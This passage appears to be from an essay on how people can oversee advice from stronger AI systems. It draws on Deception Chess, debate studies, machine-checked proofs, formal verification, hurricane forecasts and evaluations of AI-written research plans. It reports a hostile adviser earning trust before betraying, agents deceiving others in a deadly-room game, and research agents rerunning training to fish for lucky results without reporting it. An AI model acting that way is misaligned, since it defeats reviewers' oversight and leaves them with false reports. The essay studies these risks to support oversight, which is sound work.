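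The rules allow one solution that the paper doesn't discuss. The trap is harmless if the player opens the trapped door first, so a friendly adviser could suggest opening that door and then the door with the prize of 10. The player loses the prize of 2 but can see that the trap is gone. A hostile adviser can copy this only by giving up its one chance to do serious harm.

The same reasoning applies to trust earned on small decisions. A hostile adviser could give nine pieces of good advice worth 10 each and still gain overall from one trap worth 100. If an AI system has scheduled repairs at small substations for a year without trouble, the reviewer has good evidence that it is competent and that it isn't an impatient saboteur. That record is much weaker evidence of what the system would do with control of the whole grid in January, if it can tell the two situations apart. Before approving anything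 larger, the reviewer might do better to have engineers install a manual override that the system can't reach.

### One honest adviser and two liars

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, suggested a similar test with human advisers. He wanted to know whether people could get useful help from AI systems in making AI safe when they can't trust the systems' answers. Members of the online forum LessWrong played two such games. In each, a weak player faced a computer opponent with advice from three stronger players, one honest and two trying to make the weak player lose.

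*Deception Chess* (Zane, 2023) describes the first game, in which Zane was the honest adviser. The player's rating was very roughly 800 to 900, the opponent's 1200 to 1300 and the advisers' up to 1600. The player won with help. If the rating guesses are right, the player would be expected to score only about 0.09 points per game against this opponent without help.

The player nevertheless thought there was a 70% chance that Aphyer, one of the liars, was the honest adviser. The other liar had already confessed, leaving two candidates, so giving each a 50% chance would have been more accurate.

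This was partly because the player focused on judging the moves rather than the people suggesting them. The player avoided risky positions and treated agreement among all three advisers as a strong signal. The player also found it much easier to compare suggested moves than to think of good ones, which fits the view that checking is easier than producing.

The player also got lucky at move 21. Zane recommended an active queen move, and Aphyer, trying to make Zane look dishonest, invented a worry that the queen might get trapped. The player chose a quieter move. An engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, so Aphyer's made-up warning had steered the player away from Zane's mistake. Near the end, Zane suggested giving up a pawn to reach a simple winning position, but the player found this suspicious and chose another move. Zane wondered afterwards whether an honest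 adviser should avoid recommending good moves that look like tricks.

Like the hostile adviser in the door game, Aphyer had planned to build trust with almost entirely honest advice and betray the player later. But the opponent played so badly that the game was decided before the betrayal. Aphyer thought 15 more moves would probably have been enough. The other liar was less patient and lost the player's trust, but did more damage, including suggesting the player's first big mistake. Waiting is therefore risky for a liar who doesn't know how long the opportunity will last, and a reviewer could make it riskier by not announcing when the important decisions will come.

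In the second game, a beginner had advisers rated about 1900 and an opponent whose official rating of 1400 was probably too high. At move 22 one of the liars urged the beginner to capture a rook, while the honest adviser insisted that this was a horrible blunder. With time running out, the beginner took the rook, lost the queen and was checkmated 12 moves later. Afterwards the beginner was sure that the adviser who had urged the capture was a liar, though it is unclear when this suspicion formed. The player in the first game had won despite trusting a liar.

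The beginner also couldn't follow lines beyond a move or two, so the advisers had to argue from general principles. A liar can cite these just as easily, which made it harder for the honest adviser to show that the others were wrong. There is other evidence that a wider gap in skill makes supervision harder. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four games in which every supervision method the researchers tested worked less often as the supervised system became stronger.

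These two games are anecdotes. The players, advisers and opponents all differed, and nobody checked how either player would have done with no advice or with three honest advisers. Even if the conditions had been identical, one win in two games would fit a true success rate anywhere from about 1% to 99%.

### Chess without play-outs

The player could have exposed many lies by asking two advisers who disagreed to play the position out. Zane wanted to forbid this because nobody can do the same with a plan for powerful AI. Zane compared it to carrying out the advisers' plans in another galaxy to see whether the world gets destroyed. Zane also wanted to keep the advisers from using engines, since they were supposed to explain their own reasoning.

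A critic replied that such a ban has no clear boundary. For example, if one adviser says a rook move loses to a knight capture, another says the queen then wins, and the first names a bishop move that stops the queen, they are already playing the game in words. The critic suggested allowing each adviser one recommendation and perhaps one answer to a question from the player.

Zane agreed that this was a problem and thought limiting discussion or time might help. Zane also argued that real-world advisers could talk back and forth too, but that complexity and unknowns would keep their conversation very different from carrying out the plan. This seems right for most of the grid plan, since debate cannot settle whether a supplier will deliver in January.

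Limiting time is a crude way to prevent play-outs because it also prevents thinking. In the second game the beginner made the decisive mistake in a hurry, so the result doesn't show whether someone with plenty of time but no play-outs would have done better. A maze game in *The Point of No Return* (2026) suggests a possible compromise, which is to allow checking but attach a penalty to it. A guide who earns more by keeping an explorer in the maze recommends a direction, and the explorer may challenge it. A correct challenge moves the explorer two steps along the best route, and a mistaken one loses the explorer a turn. Reviewers face a similar choice when an independent study of a plan would delay it by a month.

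Even without play-outs, a player learns something about the advisers as the game goes on, because bad advice tends to lead to bad positions. Asking about a single position removes this feedback. Richard Willis did this later in November 2023 in *AI debate*, writing the parts of both advisers. In one test, readers could question an honest adviser and a deceptive one, but the advisers didn't reply to each other.

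One reader, a rusty player who guessed their Chess.com rating was about 1450, questioned both advisers at length. The reader even bluffed, claiming to distrust them both and asking about two other moves, then chose the liar's move with 75% confidence. An engine evaluated the honest adviser's move at +2, the two moves in the bluff at 0, and the liar's move at −2. The reader had checked one reply to the liar's move, a knight move, but never asked the honest adviser about the pawn capture that refuted the liar's move. Even after looking at the refutation with an engine, the reader couldn't see why Black was winning six moves later.

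In Willis's other test, readers saw a finished debate between two advisers. The same reader first favoured the honest adviser, then switched because that adviser's analysis ran past the three or so moves the reader could check. A much stronger player, with a US rating of 2100, also preferred the liar's move. The two moves were close in strength, so this was a hard test. But it shows that if people follow only advice they can understand, an honest adviser loses when the truth is harder to follow than the lie.

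### Should the player's confusion count?

The beginner in the second Deception Chess game had trouble with chess notation. At move 15 the advisers suggested advancing one pawn, but the beginner advanced the one next to it. The beginner also hadn't realised there were two liars. Zane thought the confusion about notation and rules, and the short time limit, made the result harder to interpret.

One commenter objected that they were part of what the experiment should measure. People who get advice from AI systems will also misread things, make elementary mistakes and run out of time, and a good adviser should anticipate this. Three honest advisers would probably have stopped to explain the notation. If the honest adviser didn't dare to suggest a pause for fear of seeming to waste time, that would be worth knowing too. (The honest adviser did explain some of the notation during the opening.)

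Others replied that most legal moves in a chess position are terrible, so a beginner who keeps mixing up the notation would lose no matter who advised them. One compared the test to giving a hard programming task to a grandmother who had never written code, which nobody would do in practice. The first commenter answered that people today may understand the skills needed to make a superintelligent AI safe about as well as that grandmother understands programming. Zane still thought the cases differed, because people working on that problem would at least know what they were trying to achieve.

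Whether mistakes over notation should count depends on what the game is supposed to measure. If it is meant to measure how much harm lies do, the harm from those mistakes has to be separated out, and the obvious way is to have the same beginner play a second game with three honest advisers. If it is meant to test whether a person can safely rely on such advisers at all, the mistakes should count, because a reviewer who confuses megawatts with megawatt-hours can approve a bad plan for the grid even if every adviser is honest.

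### Liars among AI agents

A commenter on the first game suggested automating the experiment with language models. *Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) describes a version with a team of four AI agents. On each turn, Stockfish offers four moves of varying quality without revealing which is best. The agents analyse the moves, discuss them and vote. They play against Stockfish limited to a rating of 2200. The researchers played 20 games in each condition and recorded the median evaluation of the final position.

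| Team | Median final evaluation, in centipawns |
|---|---|
| One agent deciding alone | 0 |
| Four honest agents | +198 |
| Three honest agents and a weak but honest player | +91 |
| Three honest agents and an early version of the liar | −116 |
| Three honest agents and an improved liar | −284.5 |
| Four honest agents, warned that one might be lying | +46.5 |
| Three honest agents and the improved liar, with the warning | +145 |

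One liar did much more damage than one weak player. The warning helped when there was a liar, but it made the honest team's play about 150 centipawns worse. The agents accused one another, and sometimes themselves. Some of the differences may be due to chance, since there were only 20 games per condition. For example, warned teams did better with the improved liar than with no liar, which is odd.

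Honest agents who had defended the best move against the majority gave it up 85% of the time when a separate detector program correctly reported that nobody looked suspicious, compared with 31% without the report. The detector worked best when it expelled a suspect for the rest of the game without reporting anything to the agents. The median then rose from −284.5 to +262, about the same as for an entirely honest team.

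Unlike in Deception Chess, all the agents except the weak player used the same model, so nobody had to judge advice from a far stronger player. The agents also saw no earlier moves or discussions, so a liar couldn't build trust over several turns. Le Mercier and colleagues limit their conclusions to chess.

Honest advisers have trouble in other games too. In *Four Bridges* (2026), one AI agent knows which room is deadly and can warn the others or mislead them. The informed agent acted deceptively in 6% of runs with GPT-5.6 Terra and in every run with Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Some agents were sceptical of honest warnings. At least one uninformed agent entered the deadly room in 94% of all runs, and only openly disclosing the danger changed this rate.

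An adviser's interests can also conflict only partly with the player's, like those of a salesperson who wants the customer to be satisfied but also to spend more. Game theory predicts that such an adviser will give only vague information if nobody can verify what it says. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and Amiri-Margavi, 2026) found that eight language models revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the theory predicts. The models mostly gave the true value plus a consistent exaggeration, which was larger when the conflict of interest was larger. A person who knew the size of the exaggeration could subtract it, but this wouldn't work with an adviser that tells the truth until the one occasion when lying would benefit it.

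Bad explanations can mislead even when nobody designed them to. In *Do Chess Explanations Reflect Model Decisions?*, Parfenova (2026) gave language models plausible but irrelevant explanations taken from other chess puzzles. These explanations made the models less likely to choose the right move.

### Judges who already have an opinion

Chess players find out whether they won, but in other experiments people judge advice without such feedback, and their existing beliefs may influence them. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), judges did worse with a more skilled adviser when they heard from only one, but better with more skilled debaters when they heard a debate. Those judges started with no strong opinions, so the experiment couldn't test for confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes.

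In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recorded people's beliefs about unfamiliar scientific topics before giving them AI advice. Reading a debate between two copies of a language model raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Questioning a single adviser, which argued for a true or a false answer as instructed, didn't help, and accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement from debate is encouraging but smaller than it looks, because there were only two possible answers and the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing.

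Real advisers are usually right more than half the time, which creates a different bias. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told 192 people that a language model was correct most of the time but not always. Its initial answers were right on three of the four questions each person saw. People were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards, but would have scored 75% by always accepting its initial answer. Showing people the model's arguments for both answers made them more accurate when its initial answer was wrong, but didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy. In a second study, people who researched a model's answers online became more confident in those answers even when the answers were wrong.

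The models in these studies are old, and better ones will be right more often. As models improve, accepting every answer becomes an even better policy on average, and reviewers get less practice at catching mistakes. But a hostile adviser can choose when to be wrong. If it gives good advice on 99 small decisions and lies about the largest one, a reviewer who accepts everything will be right 99% of the time and still approve the harmful plan.

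## Mathematics, software and weather forecasts, which keep some of the conditions

A reviewer who can't rule out a hostile adviser needs a way to check advice without trusting whoever gave it. Mathematicians can use a proof assistant, which is a computer language for writing proofs together with a program that checks whether each step follows from earlier ones. In Scientific American's *AI Took on the Math Olympiad*, a mathematician imagines receiving a purported proof in a letter written in unfamiliar handwriting. Judging it would take hours of study. If the sender had written it for a proof assistant, the program could check the logic, and the mathematician would only have to understand what the theorem states.

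Mathematics meets the same three conditions as chess. The rules of logic are fixed, mathematicians agree on what it takes to prove a given statement, and a computer can check the proof. This check is stronger than a play-out because a proof covers every case.

### Seventeen million lines

The Riemann hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture that every zero of the zeta function, apart from the negative even numbers, has a real part of exactly 1/2. If true, it limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. For example, there are 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard estimate of this number is off by at most about 1.1 million.

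On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude. It was 17 million lines of code for the proof assistant Lean, which would take almost 12 years to read at one line every five seconds for 2,000 hours a year. Alpöge didn't release a version in ordinary mathematical prose, and he announced the result before he had mastered much of the mathematics it uses. In his note he put the length of a prose version at over 250,000 pages, but he later called that figure a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages.

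The Lean community certified the proof the next day in a post on its blog, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main library. Several separately written checkers accepted the proof, working on an inert copy so that malicious code in the original files couldn't affect them. One took less than 28 minutes (Sutherland, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

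None of this required understanding the proof. Mathematical judgment was needed only to decide whether the statement in Mathlib was the right one, and number theorists had settled that beforehand. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) describes the project that produced a formal statement of the hypothesis before anyone had a proof. Nobody could have adjusted that statement to suit the proof, just as the lying debater in the experiment with handwritten digits couldn't switch to another digit halfway through.

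The checkers are software too, so they can have bugs. In 2026 AI models became very good at finding bugs, and people discovered several in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks every proof. Breitner (2026) recalls in *Riemann con leche* that some people wondered whether AI agents might exploit such a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner hasn't seen an agent do this unasked, but created a checker in response, con-leche, with a formal proof that it can't accept a false theorem. The proof assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent, and it doesn't cover bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program.

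*Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) reports that Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof of its soundness, under Breitner's heavy supervision. So Claude helped produce both the Riemann proof and one of its checkers, which would be worrying if there were no others. But the official kernel checked con-leche's own proof, and checkers that other people had written in other programming languages also accepted the Riemann proof. These checks are much better than using a second copy of KataGo to check whether a ring of stones is safe.

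### The wrong theorem

A checked proof establishes exactly the statement in the code, which may not be the one people had in mind. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n ≥ 3, aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ. This looks right and compiles in Lean, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would soon notice this mistake because nobody can prove a false statement. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous because its proof will pass every check.

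An expert can usually spot such mistakes if the statement is short. But the statement of one famous theorem, the classification of finite simple groups, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The AI company Axiom announced a checked proof of the theorem, but the Xena post says that as of mid-November its author hadn't met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked some of the most intricate definitions. The post describes the proof's existence as the best evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, since a wrong definition would often have made the theorem false, but it is a weaker guarantee than the one for the Riemann hypothesis.

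Sometimes the code covers less than the paper it comes with. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers written by an AI model, with Lean code for 290 theorems. In about 38 of those cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper is about a conjecture that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4. Xena points out that OpenAI never claimed otherwise. Still, someone who knew only that the paper came with Lean code could easily assume that a computer had checked its main result.

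### Certainty without understanding

On 25 November, Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of the Riemann proof that is only 76,000 lines long. It passed every check that Rubinstein (2026) describes in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. At five seconds a line, a person could read it in less than three working weeks, but might still not know why the theorem is true.

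Rubinstein has also written a 265-page guide to the original proof, with help from three AI systems. It reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen other hypotheses, stated in classical terms, but proves none of them outright. Holtz (2026), in *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans*, gives a short derivation that also leaves a key arithmetic bound unproved. By early December, mathematicians knew for certain the hypothesis was true, but these explanations still relied on the Lean code for essential steps.

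In September, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had objected to this kind of progress in a declaration that Tao (2026) posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new ideas, which other mathematicians then discussed and simplified until students could learn them from a textbook. A quickly announced AI solution can leave all that work undone, and the medallists fear that nobody will do it.

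Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind replied, in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), that what counts as understanding has always changed. The human proof of the classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. Nguyen thinks it may take many mathematicians working together to interpret an AI's proof, and doesn't consider that a flaw. Both sides expect people to do the interpreting, but they disagree about whether the current rush makes this less likely.

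De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and claim that an argument isn't a proof unless people can share it, follow it and gain insight from it. The Lean code isn't a proof by that definition. The hypothesis is still true, and anyone can safely use it as a step in another argument, but someone who wants to know whether the same method would solve a related problem needs to understand the ideas behind it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, states in its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) that the principles behind its rules concern both correctness and the acceptance that comes from understanding.

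Understanding is also hard to check. AI lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them, so STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, requires every paper submitted for 2027 to include a video of an author explaining the work on camera for 20 to 30 minutes. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but not to give the talk. According to STOC's instructions, reviewers needn't watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

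The public list of submissions has 1,665 papers. If the 99 committee members split the 25-minute videos between them, each would have about 7 hours to watch. That is feasible, but it is a weak test. The committee worries about speakers who can't answer basic questions, and viewers can't question a recording. A well-rehearsed author might get through 25 minutes without understanding much, and even one who understands the paper perfectly may have made a mistake in it.

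### What a proof about software guarantees

A computer follows a program's instructions exactly, so software also has fixed rules, even though people often can't say precisely what they want from it. Checking a program takes the least work when someone has written a precise specification or an older program already does the same job.

In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and Claude did the work in 11 days under the supervision of one engineer. Even working ten hours a day, the engineer would have had only about three quarters of a second per line, which is too little time for anyone to review code. The older program helped make such an unusually fast rewrite possible, because one can run both versions on the same input and see whether they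 do the same thing.

The comparison doesn't require anyone to understand the new code, but it treats the old version as correct even where it is wrong. It also covers only the inputs somebody tries, while a formal proof can cover every possible input. An input just ten bytes long has 256^10 possible values, or about 1.2 × 10^24, and trying them all at a million per second would take 38 billion years.

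Such proofs were rare because almost nobody could afford them, as Smith (2026) notes in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Claude had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Libraries are collections of code that other programs use, for example to read a certain type of file.

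The project began with test programs that already existed. Each one passes an input to a library, and testers run it on a great many inputs to see if it crashes, a method called fuzzing. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report on the project, explains that the researchers automatically converted these tests into formal specifications, which Claude then proved. For a compiled test program of 18,000 instructions, the proof ran to about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. One such proof guarantees the following:

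The compiled test program does not crash with a memory error on any input of up to 64 MB when it runs as a single thread on a RISC-V chip.

That is far more than fuzzing can show, and it is useful because attackers often exploit memory errors to take over a computer. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, including one in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Where Claude had to fix the code before proving anything, the guarantee applies only to the fixed version.

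The guarantee doesn't cover parts of the library that the test program never uses, or programs that call the same functions in a different order. It also doesn't cover larger inputs, programs with several threads, or the different compiled code that most laptops and phones run. Nor does it ensure that the output is correct. A library could read every date in a file as 1 January 1970 and still satisfy the specification. The proof also relies on a mathematical description of the chip, which a real chip may not match.

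A proof can cover more when the specification is better. Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of the compression library zlib conforms to a published standard for the data format. The proof was possible because someone had already written down what the software should do. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is optimistic about the technology but gains little confidence from hearing that a system is "formally verified", partly because people use the term to mean such different things.

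### When the amount of code doubles

Most new code still comes without a formal proof or an older version to compare it with, so people have to read it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered a doubling of output with AI. Pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer doubled, and the share the firm later reverted didn't rise.

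The steady share of reversals is encouraging, because it might have risen if reviewers had started approving everything. But with twice as many changes, the same share means twice as many reversals, for example 40 out of 2,000 instead of 20 out of 1,000. Reversals also include only the mistakes that somebody noticed and chose to undo. An undiscovered security hole doesn't count, and if a developer corrects a mistake with another change, the correction may even count as extra output.

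If reviewers had no more time than before, they had half as long for each change. A firm can accept this for changes that are easy to undo, since using the software is a kind of test, but the same policy would be reckless for changes that delete customers' data. The average share of reversals doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of change.

### Hurricanes don't wait for an explanation

Weather forecasters work without exact rules. They know a great deal of the physics, but they can't measure the whole atmosphere, and small errors at the start grow within days. They also can't check a forecast when it arrives, but a few days later they can measure how far a storm was from its predicted position. The US National Hurricane Center normally issues a new forecast for each storm every six hours, and an average Atlantic season has 14 named storms, so these measurements accumulate quickly.

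The center has used AI models since June 2025. According to AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (2026), three-day forecasts by Google DeepMind's model are on average as good as two-day forecasts by earlier models, and the center ranks the model among its best tools. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, Lowry (2026) compares Google DeepMind's model with the center's official forecasts for the 2026 season up to 6 September. The model predicted storms' paths better, by up to 30% at five days, and their strength about as well.

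The official forecasters can look at the models' output before they decide. Their work on storm paths still had a negative value over this period by the measure of synergy that Ciancarini and Pareschi use for chess, because the model alone did better. That comparison is a little unfair to the forecasters, who try not to shift the predicted path back and forth every six hours because people deciding whether to evacuate need a forecast they can follow. The figures also stop just before the season's usual peak.

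People can score a model's predicted storm path without knowing why the model predicted it. The center publishes a written discussion with each forecast, in which a forecaster might explain that an area of high pressure is likely to push the storm west and that the models disagree about when it will turn. The explanation instead helps emergency managers decide how much to rely on a particular forecast. It may also help forecasters notice when a storm is unlike those in a model's track record.

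A track record contains less evidence than it would if each forecast were an independent test. A storm that lasts eight days gives about a dozen five-day forecasts that can be scored, but they tend to be right or wrong together because the weather is much the same for all of them. For comparing two models, a season of 14 storms is therefore closer to 14 trials than to hundreds. Fourteen trials are still enough to reveal a large difference. If the two models were equally good, the chance that a particular one would win on at least 12 of the 14 storms would be about 0.65%.

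Forecasts have another advantage. A storm's path doesn't depend on what anyone predicted, so it tests every model, including the ones nobody believed. With plans, only the approved one gets a result. A reviewer who rejects a plan for the power grid never finds out how it would have worked, and can't easily tell whether the rejections are making things better or worse.

### Which conditions each field keeps

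| Field | Fixed rules | Agreed goal | Cheap check | Many repeated trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes, to win | Yes, by play-out | Yes, as many as anyone wants |
| Machine-checked mathematics | Yes | Yes for proving a given statement, but not for what counts as understanding | Yes, usually within hours | Not needed, since one valid proof is enough |
| Proof of a security property | Yes, in a model of the chip | Yes, for the stated property | Yes | Not needed within the model |
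| Rewrite of an existing program | Yes | Mostly, to behave like the original | Yes, for the inputs someone tries | Yes |
| New software | Yes | Often only partly stated | Partly, through tests and human review | Some, as people use it |
| Hurricane forecast | Only roughly known | Yes, to predict position and strength | Yes, after a few days | Yes, many each season |
| One-off policy plan | No | Often disputed | No | No |

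In most of these fields, people can use results without following the reasoning because they have either an easy way to check them or a track record of many scored trials. A valid Lean proof is still valid if its author meant harm, but a track record protects people much less against a hostile source, as in the door game with the trap. Track records work for hurricane forecasts partly because the forecasting model doesn't choose the storms and has no incentive to be wrong.

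When a claim is easy to check, checking it can therefore replace trusting its author or explaining why it is true. Someone still has to judge whether it was the right claim to check and whether its assumptions hold, as with the maintenance timetable for the power stations.

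## Plans that cannot be tried before they are approved

Forecasters learn within days how good a hurricane forecast was, but someone who approves a plan for the winter has only its text to go on. It is hard to measure how well experts judge plans from their text, because someone has to carry out the plans, including the ones that looked bad.

Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, did this with research ideas, which resemble plans because each proposes a method and a series of experiments. The ideas came from an earlier study about language models. Human experts wrote some of them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, wrote others. Other experts had already scored the ideas without knowing which were which.

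For the new study, 43 researchers chose topics they knew, and each received a random idea on one of them. People had written 19 of the ideas and the AI had written 24. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each running the experiments and writing a short paper. They could adjust the experiments but not replace the proposed method. Then 58 experts reviewed the results, again without knowing whose ideas they were.

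| Average score (1–10) | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 5.78 | 4.73 | 4.91 | 4.90 |
| Excitement | 5.65 | 3.90 | 4.40 | 4.48 |
| Effectiveness (expected, then actual) | 6.00 | 4.13 | 4.83 | 4.78 |
| Overall | 5.38 | 3.41 | 4.60 | 3.97 |

On all four measures, the AI ideas started significantly ahead of the human ones and then fell significantly further. They finished behind, but when each idea is given one average score, the final differences are small enough to be due to chance. Counting all 181 reviews separately makes most of these differences significant, but reviews of the same project aren't independent. So the experts overrated the AI ideas compared with the human ones, but the AI ideas may not have been worse.

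The early scores were also poor at predicting which ideas within each group would do well. On effectiveness, the correlation between early and late scores was 0.17 for AI ideas and 0.02 for human ones, where 1 would be perfect prediction and 0 none. For excitement about AI ideas, it was −0.32. These figures are imprecise. With 24 ideas, a measured correlation of 0.17 could reflect a true one anywhere from about −0.25 to 0.54. So the experts may have had some skill, but probably not much.

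Changes to the ideas explain little of the drop in scores. Six AI ideas called for people, such as native speakers, to judge a model's output, but the researchers used automatic judgments instead to save time and money. Without those six, the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than the human ideas' scores.

A more important reason seems to be that the first reviewers often had to assume the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that this was "pretty hard to predict". Reviewers who saw the results also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing costs. A careful reader could have found some of the problems earlier, such as one AI proposal's reliance on a dataset that doesn't exist.

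### Good ideas, poor results

Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now very old, and all the ideas were about ways to prompt language models. Studies from 2026 used newer models but addressed somewhat different questions.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the research questions of two unpublished papers. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, a $3,000 budget for using the model, and computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the two papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

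The authors found the agents' initial hypotheses similar to their own first approaches, so they might well have approved those hypotheses as proposals. The agents also did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments. But they gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, based on small tests, and wrote papers about negative results. The authors scored these papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five, so a reviewer who had approved its plan would have approved something the agent didn't do.

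Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew an AI had written the submissions. A second attempt at one of the questions, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) also reports that three of its authors' four attempts at fully automated research failed during implementation or evaluation.

A reviewer also learns little from a plan's execution if the system that did the work misreports the result. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which two models had to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

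Both models repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from the lucky ones. This can make a useless method look good, since the best of ten runs that differ only by chance will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above their mean. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its reruns at all. Kirgis and colleagues looked for this kind of misreporting in their own runs and found no significant cases. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data still didn't fully match it.

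Asking for a clearer or different plan may not help much. In *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, Li and Chen (2026) took 26 research ideas that people had carried out and paired each with a rewritten version. A judge who saw only the text preferred the rewrite in ten cases. Some of those rewrites may have been better, but nobody had tried them.

*Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (Chen, Zhao and Cohan, 2026) compares the ideas in 11,683 published papers with ideas that nine models proposed from the same background reading. Between 47% and 64% of the models' ideas were attempts to connect separate pieces of existing work, compared with 12% of the human ideas. A reviewer who asks one system for ten alternative plans may therefore get plans of much the same kind.

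### What a track record costs

If experts can't judge plans well from the text, they could instead rely on how the system's earlier plans turned out. When each plan fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of no failures in n plans is (1 − p)^n. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so after n plans with no failures, experts can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

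| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures | Engine games, at one minute each | Research projects, at 103 hours each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 30 minutes | 3,090 hours |
| 1% | 300 | 5 hours | 30,900 hours |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 50 hours | 309,000 hours |

Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 300 trials if none fail, or about 474 if one does. Running 300 trials takes an afternoon of fast engine games, or about 15 years of one researcher's full-time work. For plans that cover a whole winter in one region, 300 trials take 300 years.

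AI agents can reduce the cost of doing research. At the budget Kirgis and colleagues used, 300 projects would cost up to $900,000 plus computing for the experiments, and they could all run at once. A large company could afford that, but checking the results is harder to speed up. Each review took experts days, and each test needed an unpublished paper with willing authors. At two days per review, 300 projects would need 600 days of experts' time.

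The calculation also assumes that the next plan is a random draw from the same pool as the earlier ones. This is reasonable for a chess engine that starts every game from the same position. But 300 successful maintenance timetables would provide little evidence about the first plan to close a gas plant, even if the same system wrote them all. The assumption is also wrong for a hostile adviser that waits for an important decision before giving bad advice.

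When failures do lasting harm, collecting evidence through trials is dangerous. If the true failure rate is 1%, a series of 300 trials has a 95% chance of including at least one failure and will include three on average. Losing three chess games to learn that the rate is about 1% does no harm, but letting hospitals lose power in three winters to learn it would be terrible.

### Plans that people trust too easily

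*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested how well 248 people recruited online could review an AI agent's plans before it acted. The agent, based on the old model GPT-3.5, planned six everyday tasks, such as changing money and booking a flight, then carried them out in a simulation. Three of its plans had flaws. About half of the participants could edit the plans before the agent carried them out, and all participants said whether they trusted each plan to give the right result.

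The people who couldn't edit all judged the same plans. Averaged over the tasks, about 87% of them trusted the flawed plans and about 87% trusted the sound ones, so their trust didn't indicate which plans had flaws.

The flaws didn't always matter. The flawed plan for paying a credit card bill still gave the right result in 78% of fully automatic runs. But the plan for changing money failed every time unless somebody edited it, because it put two transactions into one step and the agent could do only one thing per step. A tutorial had explained this rule, but it was easy to overlook.

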